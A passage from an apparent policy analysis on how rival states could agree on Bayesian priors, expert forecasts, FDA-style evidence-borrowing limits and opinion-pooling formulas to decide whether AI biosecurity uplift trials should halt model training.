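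The panel's forecast for people with models was 5.2 times too high. This error has two parts, one for how hard the tasks were and one for how much the models helped:

27 / 5.2 = (12 / 6.6) × (2.25 / 0.79)

The forecast for people without models was too high by a factor of 1.8, and the forecast ratio was too high by a factor of about 2.8. On the log scale, the first error accounts for a little over a third of the total error and the second for the rest.

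The virologists had the worst forecasts of both success rates, but their risk ratio of 1.33 was the closest to the observed one and almost matches the pooled estimate of 1.42. The superforecasters got the base rate nearly right and made most of their error on the effect. Parry and colleagues scored forecasts of the success rates, so they rank the superforecasters first. A halt rule based on the risk ratio needs a good forecast of the effect, and the ranking reverses on that measure. This comparison is rough because each ratio divides one group median by another and may not match what a typical member believed. The differences between groups are also noisy.

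Parry and colleagues conclude that the models were less useful than people expected. The trial supports this less firmly than it seems to. With only five successes among 76 people, the true base rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 15%, which includes the forecast of 12%. The wide interval around the risk ratio also includes the forecast of 2.25. Only the forecast of 27% for people with models was clearly wrong. If the true rates were 4% and 9%, for instance, the panel would have been right about the models' relative effect but badly wrong about how hard the task was, and the observed counts would not be very surprising.

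The decision to halt training would also have depended on which group supplied the prior. Suppose each group's ratio is the center of a prior with a standard deviation of 0.42, the same as for the skeptical and enthusiastic priors. After the pooled analysis, the probability of a doubling is 18% with the superforecasters' prior, 7% with the virologists' and 23% with the whole panel's, which is higher than with the enthusiastic prior. With a threshold of 10%, training would halt under the superforecasters' and whole panel's priors but not under the virologists'.

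### How the forecasters revised their estimates

The institute also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

To find out how trial results would affect these estimates, the institute asked the forecasters to imagine the trial repeated in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of people with models succeeded, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, against 5% without models, it rose to 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A fivefold uplift thus raised the estimated risk by a factor of about 2.3. If the same relationship held for smaller uplifts, a doubling of success would raise the risk by a factor of about 1.4, to just over 0.4%.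 Negotiators could use estimates like these to choose the effect threshold, because the estimates connect success in a laboratory to the harm that a halt is meant to prevent.

Stating such estimates in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute reports that the range covering the middle half of the estimates narrowed substantially.

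The panel also agreed closely about the next trial. The median forecast for people with models in a 2026 repeat was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. The panel expected 11% by 2030.

This convergence is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the forecasters became more accurate. They saw the results and their peers' forecasts together, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from learning from the data and how much from copying each other. If the true success rate were 7%, chance would typically move a 77-person group's result by about three percentage points either way, more than the gap between most of their forecasts. They may also have settled on too low a number, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice.

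### Correcting for optimism

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 100 projects with 53,298 forecasts and had results for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the experiments' effects, though the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. But forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others, which supports weighting people by their record.

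Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, is more pessimistic. In five studies, the predictions of 640 professional behavioral scientists were no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often worse. In the uplift trial, a forecast of no effect would have been closer to the result on the primary endpoint than the ratio forecast by the superforecasters, the virologists or the whole panel.

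DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. The Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the forecasts, suggests shrinking them toward realistic benchmarks. For a risk ratio, the simplest version multiplies the logarithm of the forecast by a factor k:

corrected log RR = k × forecast log RR

A k of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a k of 0 reduces it to no uplift. A k of 0.5 halves the logarithm, which turns the panel's 2.25 into 1.5. If the spread stays the same, the probability of a doubling, as calculated after the pooled analysis, falls from 23% to 9%, and the verdict changes from halt to continue.

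So the value of k matters a great deal, and one trial provides very little information about it. The logarithm is 0.33 for the pooled estimate and 0.81 for the forecast, so the best estimate of k is about 0.4. But the uncertainty in the trial gives k a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. That interval includes both 1, which would mean the forecasts need no correction, and 0, which would mean everyone should ignore them. Estimating k to within 0.2 would take about 15 trials of this precision, or more than seven years at two trials a year, even if the bias were the same in all of them.

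Analysts also risk counting the trial twice. If they use it to choose k and then update the corrected prior on the same trial, its reassuring result lowers the probability of danger both times. They may therefore use k only for later trials.

The 66 social science projects provide better evidence of bias, but they concern a different kind of experiment. With AI, forecasters may also make the opposite error. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. A correction based on cash grants and nudges could shrink a forecast that was already too low. The studies justify some skepticism about large forecast effects, perhaps enough to include a shrunken version of the panel's prior beside the original, but they do not justify a single correction that both states must accept.

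### A trial built on fifteen doctors' opinions

Medical researchers have used priors elicited from experts where data are too scarce for anything else. Polyarteritis nodosa, a disease of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million and is nearly always fatal without treatment. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer, so doctors wanted to know whether a less toxic drug, mycophenolate mofetil, worked about as well. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, calculated that a conventional trial would need 513 patients per group and take well over 30 years. They instead planned MYPAN, a Bayesian trial with 40 children.

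Fifteen specialists from the EU and Turkey met for two days. They first practiced on a jar of pink and black wooden blocks, guessing the share of pink ones, then seeing how samples from the jar changed their probability curves. For the real questions, each doctor answered alone and checked the resulting curves with a statistician. Their opinions differed widely. One gave the new drug a 63% chance of being better than the old one, and another gave it 10%.

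The group then discussed these answers, starting with the most extreme. The doctors found it especially useful to see each prior's effective sample size, which is the number of patients whose data would provide as much information as the prior. When they saw this number for their opinion about the difference between the drugs, they became less certain of that opinion. By the next morning, a majority had agreed that the most likely remission rates were 70% for the old drug and 65% for the new one.

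The organizers also had unpublished results from a trial of the same drugs in a related disease, mostly in adults. They asked the doctors how relevant that trial was before showing them its results, which is a good way to stop people from discounting evidence they dislike. The trial had 70 patients in each group, but it added the equivalent of only 12 patients to the prior for the old drug's remission rate and 9 per group to the prior for the comparison. These correspond to power prior discounts of roughly 0.17 and 0.13. An expert panel can supply the discount on old evidence as well as the prior.

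The final prior put the most likely remission rates at 74% for the old drug and 71% for the new one. It carried as much information as data from 17 patients on the old drug's rate and from 48 patients per group on the comparison. The trial recruited 11 children. According to *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide for remission induction* (2021), 4 of 5 went into remission on the old drug and 4 of 6 on the new one. The posterior estimates were 75% and 71%, almost the same as the doctors' prior estimates.

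In the comparison between the drugs, the prior was equivalent to data from 96 patients and the trial had 11, so about nine tenths of the information came from opinion. That can be reasonable for a disease this rare, where the alternative is no trial and the doctors all want the right answer. A state told to halt training on the same basis would object, with some justification, that the panel had decided the matter before the trial began. The FDA is also wary of priors based on opinion. A treaty could cap an elicited prior's effective sample size at some fraction of the trial's, so that the data could outweigh it.

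### Shared errors, chosen panels and loyal experts

A large panel may contain much less independent information than its size suggests, because experts read the same papers and talk to the same people. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 77 experts provide about as much information as 3.2 independent ones. Adding a thousand more would raise that only to 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for uplift, but most of the institute's panel made errors in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier survey, also found a median baseline risk of 0.3% a year among experts. The agreement between the two surveys would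 be more reassuring if their respondents had drawn on different evidence.

Mixing professions on a panel doesn't help much when everyone lacks the same information. The institute's survey partly tested this by combining three kinds of forecaster, and every group's median was still too high. The missing information in this case was how hard novices would find the tasks, so a pilot with novices might have helped more than additional experts.

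Someone also has to choose the panel. Of the 25 eligible doctors who expressed interest in the MYPAN meeting, 15 could attend, and Hampson and colleagues warn that volunteers may not represent those who stayed away. In the uplift example, replacing superforecasters with virologists changes the verdict. States could agree on membership criteria and let each side name half the panel, but they would still argue about whether forecasting skill or laboratory experience should count more.

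Calibration questions are one way to settle that argument with evidence. The institute scored its forecasters on 12 questions about the trial, and the best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% instead of 0.3%, a small change given the 200-fold spread in the full panel. But all 12 questions came from one trial, so a forecaster who guessed that the tasks were very hard would have scored well on many of them. Cooke's method has a long record in other fields, but researchers have not yet shown that it identifies the people who best predict uplift.

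The most serious problem for rival states is that an expert may give the answer a government wants. Suppose 15 experts all put the risk ratio at 1.5, and the parties average their answers on the log scale. If one expert says 10 instead, the center of the prior moves to 1.7. With the spread used above, the decision changes from continuing to halting at 1.54, so that one answer is enough to cause a halt. Using the median would prevent a single expert from changing the decision, but it would not protect against half the panel acting on instructions.

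Calibration questions give little protection against deliberate slanting, because an expert can answer ten questions about virology honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant the one answer that matters. Recorded reasons are more useful, because a rival's scientists can check whether they support the estimate and whether the same expert reasoned differently about an earlier model. They work best if the experts also say in advance how each possible trial result would change their estimates. Rewards for accuracy could also help if they outweighed an expert's loyalty to an employer or a country.

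None of these protections has faced a real test of this kind. The MYPAN doctors came from many countries but wanted the same thing, and the institute's forecasters had no stake in whether a training run continued.

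## How does the US device regulator settle disputes over borrowed evidence?

A company that applies to the US Food and Drug Administration has a stake in the prior, much as a rival state would. If its earlier studies went well, it wants them to count for a lot, while the agency worries that they will hide a bad result in the new trial. The FDA mainly handles this by agreeing on the prior with the company before the trial starts. It also has two numerical checks on how much the prior contributes, and it makes the final decision itself. States could copy the early agreement and one of the checks, but the other check fails under a halt rule with a low probability threshold.

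### Agreement before the trial

In its 2010 guidance on medical devices, the FDA advises companies to discuss their prior evidence with the agency before a study begins. The two sides then agree on the prior and the model that will combine it with the new data. This often takes several rounds, and the agency suggests a formal meeting may be appropriate. A company that later changes the prior or the model "may imperil the scientific validity" of its results. The FDA also tells companies not to switch between a Bayesian and a conventional analysis once a trial has begun.

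The company should look for as many good sources of evidence as possible, such as foreign trials, patient registries and pilot studies. It must include studies that went badly for the device as well as those that went well. This requirement would be even more useful under a halt rule, because both states would be tempted to leave studies out, in opposite directions, whereas in a device application only the company is.

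The FDA sets a harder test for whether an earlier trial is similar enough to borrow from. Doctors should have no reason to expect higher or lower results from the new trial than from the old one. Statisticians call such trials exchangeable. An old uplift trial fails this test, because almost anyone would expect a newer AI model to help novices more than its predecessor did. The guidance does allow a statistical adjustment, such as the bias term described earlier, for a predictable difference.

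Borrowing evidence is easier for devices. The FDA notes that they usually work by physical means and have local effects, so results from one generation can predict those of the next if the changes are minor. An early example is TRANSCAN, a scanner that measures how breast tissue conducts electricity and that doctors use alongside mammography. Its maker used a hierarchical model to combine the main study with earlier studies of the scanner, which reduced the number of new patients it needed. The FDA approved the device in 1999.

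The agency prefers priors based on data to priors based on expert opinion. It warns that an opinion-based prior could delay or endanger approval if the outside specialists who review applications on an advisory panel disagree with the experts. A panel may also question a prior that the company and the agency have both accepted, so the company should be ready to defend its choice and show how the conclusion changes under other priors.

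This is an awkward precedent for a treaty, because if outsiders could reopen the prior after the results came in, the state that disliked the verdict would always ask them to. The FDA can accept this risk because its panels only advise it.

Companies also send the agency their data and program code, and its statisticians check the calculations. Rival states could do the same without trusting each other, since each could run the code itself. The checks would catch errors and tampering in the analysis, but not a slanted prior.

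### Two limits on a strong prior

The "claim" is the statement that a trial is meant to support, for example that a device works better than an older one. The FDA recommends calculating the probability of the claim under the prior alone. This probability should not be too high and, in particular, should be lower than the posterior probability required for success. Suppose success requires 97.5% and the prior already gives the claim 98%. The company could then succeed with a trial that found nothing or even went slightly against the device.

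The other limit uses the effective sample size, which expresses the information in the whole analysis as a number of participants:

ESS = n × V1 / V2

Here n is the number of people in the new trial. V1 is the variance of the estimated effect (the square of its standard deviation) without borrowing, and V2 is the variance with borrowing. Subtracting n from the ESS gives the number of participants "borrowed" from earlier evidence. If a trial has 100 patients and borrowing cuts the variance by a third, the ESS is 150 and the company has borrowed 50 patients. If the company borrows more patients than the trial has, the FDA says the prior may be too strong.

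The agency treats both limits as flexible and decides case by case what is "too high" or "too informative". It suggests that the company can discount the earlier data, cap the number of patients it borrows, make the new trial larger, or accept a higher threshold for success, such as 99% instead of 97%. If the design includes early looks at the data, the company can also plan fewer of them or start them later.

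The FDA also lists changing how the company calculates the false-positive rate, for instance by averaging over the prior. This may be a reasonable technical choice between a regulator and a company, but a rival state would suspect that the other side was changing the test because it had failed.

### Applying the limits to the uplift trial

In the pooled analysis of the 153-person trial, the variance on the log scale is 0.1024 with a flat prior and 0.0648 with the skeptical prior. The effective sample size is

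153 × 0.1024 / 0.0648 = 242

so the skeptical prior adds about 89 participants. This is fewer than 153, and the prior passes the limit on borrowing. The enthusiastic prior has the same spread, so it also adds 89 and also passes. The calculation ignores where a prior is centered, which makes it attractive for a treaty because it favors neither side.

Both priors fail if the rule uses the trial's primary endpoint instead. That endpoint provides much less information, so the same priors count as about 320 participants, more than twice the size of the trial. The parties could fix this by running a trial with at least 320 people. A treaty that adopted this limit would therefore have to specify which outcome to use before the parties could judge whether a prior was acceptable.

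The limit rules out extreme cases but leaves many disputes open. The prior in MYPAN, a trial in a rare childhood disease, was worth 96 patients when the trial had only 11, so it would have far exceeded the limit. The invented earlier study, which counts as 174 participants at full weight, would need a discount of 0.88 or lower to meet the limit. But discounts of 0.5 and 0.6, which gave opposite verdicts in that example, are both well within it.

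The limit on the claim's prior probability has a much larger effect. In the running example, the claim is that the model more than doubles novices' success, and the halt threshold is 10%. The skeptical prior gives the claim a 5% probability and passes. The enthusiastic prior gives the claim a 50% probability, which would trigger a halt before any trial, so under the FDA's approach that prior would have to change.

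With the same spread, the most pessimistic prior within the limit is centered on a risk ratio of about 1.17. Under that prior, the pooled analysis gives a probability of only about 5% that the risk doubles, so training continues. The trial would have had to find a risk ratio above about 1.63 to produce a halt. Although the limit looks like a neutral technical safeguard, adopting it would settle the dispute in favor of the state that wants to continue training.

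### Why a limit for approvals goes wrong for halts

A company seeking approval faces a high threshold, often around 97.5%, so the limit excludes only priors that make success nearly certain. A company's prior that its device has an 80% chance of working passes easily, as does a doctor's prior of 20%.

With a halt threshold of 10%, the same limit excludes everyone who puts the chance of danger above 10% before the trial. This rules out someone who is completely undecided, and someone at the tipping point found earlier, who puts the chance at about one in four and for whom the trial decides the matter.

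Which priors satisfy the limit also depends on how the parties word the claim. Suppose they restate the same rule so that the claim is that the model is safe, and training may continue only if the probability of safety is at least 90%. The skeptical prior now fails because it gives safety a 95% probability in advance, and the enthusiastic prior passes because it gives safety 50%. No prior can satisfy the limit under both wordings, since it would have to give danger a probability both below and above 10%.

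For a medical device, the choice of wording is clear because the product stays off the market until the company proves its case, and the limit protects that default. States would first have to agree on what happens if there is no trial, and much of their dispute is about that.

Some of the FDA's remedies also have the opposite effect under a halt rule. Discounting earlier evidence normally makes a company's claim less probable in advance, because it spreads an optimistic prior over less optimistic values. But in the skeptical prior, danger lies in the far tail, so spreading the prior out makes danger more probable. If the parties widened the skeptical prior until it met the limit on borrowing for the primary endpoint, its standard deviation would rise from 0.42 to 0.61, and the prior probability of a doubling would rise from 5% to 13%. The prior would then trigger a halt before the trial,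 even though it is centered on no uplift.

Raising the success threshold is no better, because it makes a regulator more careful about approving a product but makes a halt rule more likely to miss a danger. The enthusiastic prior would pass only if c were above 50%, which would mean counting a needless halt as worse than a missed danger.

The limit on prior probability would work as intended under the non-inferiority rule described earlier, which requires a 97.5% probability that the risk ratio is below 2. The skeptical prior (95%) and the enthusiastic prior (50%) would both meet the limit. After the pooled analysis, they would give safety probabilities of about 97% and 82% respectively. Both are below 97.5%, so training would stop under either prior, though only narrowly under the skeptical one.

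For a halt rule with a low threshold, a better check is whether the trial could overturn a prior that was wrong. The FDA already asks companies for the information this needs, in tables that show how often a design would support the claim under various true effects. For the uplift trial, the figures are:

| Prior | Outcome the rule uses | Participants borrowed | If the prior is wrong, chance that the trial corrects its verdict |
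|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Pooled analysis | 89 | 64% |
| Enthusiastic | Pooled analysis | 89 | 71% |
| Skeptical | Primary endpoint | About 320 | 45% |
| Enthusiastic | Primary endpoint | About 320 | 13% |

The skeptical prior is wrong here if the model doubles success, and the enthusiastic prior is wrong if the model gives no uplift. A treaty could require a chance of at least 60% in both cases. The pooled analysis would meet this requirement with either prior, but the primary endpoint would fail it with both. Unlike the limit on prior probability, this requirement doesn't depend on which state makes the claim.

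### What changes in the 2026 draft

In a notice dated January 12, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on its draft guidance for drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, by March 13 so that it could consider them before working on a final version. The FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation". Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, takes the draft's main message to be that companies must justify a Bayesian design in detail, not merely that "Bayes is allowed".

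The draft accepts skeptical priors in some circumstances, such as when several closely related drugs have already failed or when a new drug is likely to improve only slightly on an existing one. The FDA adds that such priors have not been standard practice in drug development. A state that wanted a skeptical prior for an AI model could likewise try to argue from earlier failures, citing the RAND planning experiment and Anthropic's eight-person pilot, but failures with old models are weak evidence about a much better one.

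Companies must also look for evidence that "may suggest skepticism" about whether or how well a drug works. They must set their criteria for choosing studies in advance, list each source they left out, and explain why they left it out. This guards against too much optimism, the error a drug company is most likely to make. A treaty would have to require evidence on both sides.

The 2026 draft is somewhat more open to expert judgment than the 2010 guidance. The FDA says a formal elicitation may help decide how much to borrow, which is a narrower job than supplying the whole prior. The company must consult the FDA first and fix the method in advance. The MYPAN doctors did something similar when they judged the relevance of a related trial before seeing its results. The FDA also sees an advantage in choosing the borrowing method before seeing the results to be borrowed. States could do this for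 uplift trials still in progress, but not for published ones.

The clearest change concerns false positives. In 2010 the FDA asked companies to report how often their trial design would lead to approval of a device that didn't work. It aimed for "reasonable control" of that rate, but was willing to relax the standard if the earlier evidence was good. In its 2026 draft, the FDA still uses the false-positive rate for many trials that don't borrow earlier evidence, but advises against using it to measure how much a trial borrows.

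The agency's first reason is that the false-positive rate is calculated as if the drug has no effect, while a company that borrows favorable results has already assumed that the drug probably has one. Its second is that adaptive methods borrow less when the new result is close to zero, so the rate can look reassuring even if the design would borrow heavily in other cases.

The uplift trial also shows why negotiators would need to see both the false-halt rate under a prior and the prior's effective sample size. The skeptical prior lowers the share of harmless models that the 10% rule halts from 19% to 4%, and the enthusiastic prior raises it to 29%. Both priors add the equivalent of 89 participants, but judged by false halts, the enthusiastic one seems to borrow a great deal and the skeptical one less than nothing. The rate shows the direction in which a prior shifts the verdict, and the effective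 sample size shows how strongly.

The draft keeps the effective sample size as a measure but doesn't set a maximum. The FDA suggests comparing the prior's effective sample size with the planned trial's size. It also suggests calculating the effective sample size over the whole range of plausible results, because an adaptive prior carries more weight after some results than others. The FDA expects companies to show how their conclusions would change with more or less borrowing.

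### Rebyota

The draft's example of borrowing from an earlier trial is Rebyota, an enema of bacteria from donated human stool. Doctors use it to prevent repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium linked to 15,000 to 30,000 deaths a year in the US. The company, Rebiotix, originally planned two phase 3 trials (the large, late trials that usually support approval) with about 300 patients each.

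Rebiotix could not recruit enough trial participants. The FDA had relaxed its rules in 2013 to let doctors give unapproved stool transplants to patients who had not responded to standard treatment, according to a briefing document for the agency's advisers (FDA, 2022). Patients who could get a transplant outside the trial had little reason to risk a placebo. Rebiotix proposed running only one phase 3 trial and borrowing data from its smaller phase 2 trial.

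The two sides agreed on a hierarchical model, which would borrow more if the two trials gave similar results. They also agreed on two thresholds for the probability that Rebyota was better than a placebo. A probability above about 99.93% could count as two successful trials, and one above about 97.5% would count as one.

The table shows how much the borrowing mattered. The probabilities for each trial alone come from a simple calculation using the published counts and a flat prior. The last row gives the FDA's figures.

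| Data | Success with placebo | Success with Rebyota | Difference | Probability that Rebyota is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, single dose | 44.2% | 64.1% | 19.9 points | 97% |
| Phase 3 alone | 62.4% | 71.2% | 8.8 points | 92% |
| Phase 3 with borrowing | 57.5% | 70.6% | 13.1 points | 99.1% |

Rebyota passed the lower of the two thresholds, but it would have missed both without the phase 2 data. Borrowing those data reduced the uncertainty about as much as adding 70 patients to the 262 analyzed would have. That is well within the 2010 limit on borrowing, although the device guidance did not apply to this product. The phase 2 result gave the claim a prior probability of 97%, just below the 97.5% limit. Borrowed evidence can therefore decide the outcome without exceeding either limit.

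Most of the increase in the estimated benefit came from the placebo group. Borrowing lowered the estimated success rate with Rebyota by less than a percentage point, but lowered the rate with placebo by about five. This made the similarity of the patients in the two trials especially important.

According to the FDA's transcript of the public meeting in September 2022, advisory committee member Holly Janes pointed out that patients in phase 2 had done noticeably worse and asked whether the two populations were too different to combine. Phase 2 patients generally needed at least two recurrences of the infection to enter, while one was enough in phase 3. Rebiotix's representative, Lindy Bancke, agreed that the phase 2 patients were sicker but said that the results hardly changed when the model accounted for earlier infections.

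Janes also asked when the company had decided to borrow. Bancke said that it had added the plan while phase 3 was recruiting. Rebiotix had fixed its prior after seeing the phase 2 results it would borrow, but before anyone had seen the phase 3 data by treatment group. The 2026 draft describes a stricter practice, in which the company chooses the method without knowing either set of results.

The committee's chair, Hana El Sahly, asked how many phase 2 patients the analysis had borrowed. The FDA's statistician said the number depended on how similar the trials were and passed the question to the company. Scott Berry, the company's consultant, said the model borrowed from the estimated effects rather than from a particular set of patients. He was correct, but the chair's question was reasonable, and reporting an effective sample size would answer it directly.

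To make the trials more comparable, the agency had already asked Rebiotix during its review to apply the phase 3 definitions of who counted in the analysis to the phase 2 data, and to match the follow-up periods. This raised the probability that Rebyota was better from 98.6% to 99.1%. Rebiotix had also found that its original phase 2 data wrongly left out six patients who had joined the trial but never received a dose. It kept the flawed data in its main analysis, as its plan required, and reported a corrected version alongside.

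These changes caused no serious dispute because every version led to the same conclusion, but similar changes might cause one under a treaty. A rival would find it hard to accept that the other side had redefined the borrowed data after the trial ended, particularly if the change favored that side. Banning all changes, though, would have forced everyone to rely on data with a known mistake. A treaty would need a way to correct errors, ideally one that requires reporting both versions of the result, as happened here.

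The result also depended on the effect threshold. The FDA's statistician told the committee that the probability of any benefit was 99.1%, but that it fell to 93% for a benefit above 5 percentage points and to about 72% for one above 10 points. If the agreement had required a 97.5% probability of a benefit of at least 5 points, Rebyota would have failed.

The committee voted 13 to 4 that the data supported Rebyota's effectiveness, and 12 to 4 with one abstention that they supported its safety. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022) records that some members doubted the statistical robustness of the Bayesian result because the trial was small. Others found it persuasive enough given how serious the disease is and how hard it was to recruit patients. The FDA approved Rebyota later that year.

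Rebyota's approval was defensible, but it rested on more than the calculation. The treatment had missed the threshold at which one trial could replace two, and the agency and its advisers then considered how much patients needed a treatment and how hard it would be to run another trial. A halt rule that left this much to judgment would let each state argue that its own case was the exception.

### The power to refuse

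The FDA's guidance is advice, and a company may use another method if it satisfies the law. Companies still have a strong reason to follow the guidance, because the agency that comments on the prior before the trial later decides whether they can sell the product. When the FDA asked for a new analysis of Rebyota, Rebiotix supplied one. If a company and the FDA cannot agree on a prior, the agency can refuse the application, which keeps the product off the market.

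No authority can refuse the US or China permission to train an AI model. A state that dislikes a proposed prior can reject it and continue training, so a failure to agree favors whichever state wants to continue. States would also have nobody to make the case-by-case judgments the FDA relies on, so their agreement would have to set out the limits on the prior, the accepted remedies and the procedure for correcting errors before the first trial. Each state would have to expect the other to keep to these terms after an unwelcome result.

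## How can several states' priors be combined into one verdict?

If nobody can impose a prior on rival states, they could agree beforehand on an opinion pool, a formula that merges their separate priors into one. Even if every state honestly reports what it believes, the two standard formulas give opposite verdicts on the 153-person trial, and neither has every property negotiators would want.

### Two kinds of average

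The linear pool is a weighted average of the parties' probabilities:

pooled(RR) = w1 × prior1(RR) + w2 × prior2(RR)

The weights w1 and w2 are the parties' shares of influence, and they sum to 1. The logarithmic pool uses a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them:

pooled(RR) ∝ prior1(RR)^w1 × prior2(RR)^w2

If two equally weighted states assign probabilities of 4% and 16% to the same risk ratio, the ordinary average is 10% and the geometric average is 8%. When the states disagree, the geometric averages over all possible risk ratios sum to less than 1, so the last step is to rescale them so they sum to 1.

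The skeptical and enthusiastic priors have the same standard deviation, 0.42 on the log scale, and center on risk ratios of 1 and 2. If the two priors get equal weight, the logarithmic pool is a normal curve with that same standard deviation, centered halfway between them on the log scale, at a risk ratio of 1.41. The equally weighted linear pool has the same center but a larger standard deviation, 0.54, because it keeps both states' priors in full.

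| Prior | Probability of RR above 2 before the trial | After the pooled analysis | Verdict at c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 5% | 3% | Continue |
| Enthusiastic | 50% | 18% | Halt |
| Linear pool | 27.5% | 10.4% | Halt |
| Logarithmic pool | 20% | 8.1% | Continue |

So two states could agree on the trial, the thresholds and each other's priors and still reach a stalemate over which kind of average to use.

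In the linear pool, the states' disagreement adds uncertainty, whereas the logarithmic pool favors values where their priors overlap. The logarithmic pool can therefore give a range of values a higher probability than any of the states does. Both states give a 22% probability to a risk ratio between 1.2 and 1.67, and so does the linear pool, but the logarithmic pool gives it 30%. If the priors were centered on 1 and 4 instead, each state would give about 16% to a ratio between 1.5 and 2.67, while the logarithmic pool would give about 50%.

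The linear pool has the opposite fault. With this spread, once the two centers differ by more than a factor of about 2.3, the pooled curve has two peaks, which seems a poor representation of a shared belief. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a proof that, for curves of the same general type as the normal curve, only the logarithmic pool always avoids this double peak.

### Before or after the trial?

The states could pool their priors and then update the result, or each could update its own prior and then pool the posteriors. Under the linear pool, the two methods give different answers.

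After a trial as precise as the pooled analysis that found a risk ratio of 3, the skeptic would give a 50% probability to a ratio above 2, and the enthusiast 84%. These posteriors average about 67%. If the states pool their priors before updating, the probability is about 80%.

The difference arises because Bayes' theorem changes the weights inside a linear pool. A risk ratio of 3 is a much bigger surprise to the skeptic than to the enthusiast, so the skeptic's share falls from 50% to 13%:

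0.13 × 50% + 0.87 × 84% = 80%

Pooling first can be defended because it rewards good predictions, and the enthusiast predicted the result better. But a state that had negotiated for half the influence might not accept that one trial could leave it with an eighth.

In the real trial the order hardly matters, because the result fell almost midway between the two priors. Pooling first gives 10.4% and pooling afterwards gives 10.6%. With a 10% threshold, the order changes the verdict only if the observed risk ratio falls between about 1.37 and 1.38. The order matters more under a high threshold. In the imagined trial, a 75% threshold would halt training only if the states pooled first.

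The logarithmic pool gives 69% in either order. To see why, write L for the likelihood of the trial's results. If each state updates first, the pool is proportional to

(prior1 × L)^w1 × (prior2 × L)^w2 = prior1^w1 × prior2^w2 × L^(w1 + w2)

The weights sum to 1, so the last term is L, and the right-hand side is what the states get by pooling first and then updating.

Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) credit the term to Madansky in 1964 in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. According to RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, Madansky's idea was that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that only the logarithmic pool has this property under certain technical conditions.

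Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a practical reason to want a pooling rule that yields the same result whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. If the order matters, someone can change the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose evidence. A state that had finished a pilot study could, without lying, publish it before or after the pooling, whichever suited it. Under the logarithmic pool, the timing would make no difference.

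The proof requires both states to use the same likelihood, L. If one thinks the trial overstated uplift and the other thinks it understated it, their likelihoods differ, and pooling the priors before updating is undefined until they agree on which likelihood to use. The treaty therefore has to specify how to interpret the trial, including any bias term, before this property can apply.

### What the logarithmic pool costs

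The logarithmic pool multiplies the states' probabilities, so if one state gives no probability to a risk ratio above 2, the pool gives it none either, whatever the other state believes and whatever any trial finds. The linear pool would still give half weight to the enthusiast's 50%, for a probability of 25% before the trial. If each state rules out everything the other considers possible, the logarithmic pool doesn't exist, which is why Dietrich and List define it only for parties that give every possibility some probability.

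Banning zeros doesn't remove the problem, because very small numbers have nearly the same effect. Suppose two states pool only their probabilities that the model is dangerous, and one reports 1 in 10,000 while the other reports 50%. The linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool about 1%. If the treaty required every state to report at least 1%, the logarithmic pool would still give only 9%, so the more doubtful state could keep training going under a rule that halts it at 10%.

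*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the logarithmic pool's sensitivity to tiny probabilities as a virtue, since an expert who gives something a tiny probability may know why it can't happen. It also reports that the logarithmic pool has typically done better than the linear one on real forecasts, which is a good reason to use it for forecasters with a track record. But a state that says 1 in 10,000 about a new AI model has no comparable record, and it is hard to justify such confidence from a handful of small trials.

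The logarithmic pool's answer also depends on whether the parties pool whole curves or single probabilities. In the table above, they pooled whole curves and got 8.1% after the trial. If they had pooled only their posterior probabilities of dangerous uplift, 3% and 18%, the same formula would have given 7.5%. The linear pool gives the same answer whether the parties average whole posterior curves or only these two probabilities. Dietrich and List cite a theorem that, when there are more than two possibilities, only linear pools both preserve unanimous opinions and make an event's pooled probability depend solely on the parties' probabilities for that event. Because of the second property, nobody can change the answer by adding questions to the agenda or splitting them up.

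No formula avoids both problems, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). The paper also reports an objection by the statistician Dennis Lindley and others that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so needn't behave like a person's. That is a fair philosophical point, but in a treaty each inconsistency is a loophole. Negotiators can close these loopholes by writing the order of steps and the exact question into the treaty. The veto would be harder to remove this way, since any floor on reported probabilities is itself a decision about the prior. On balance, the linear pool looks safer for a halt rule, provided that the treaty fixes the order of steps.

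### Evidence that only one side has

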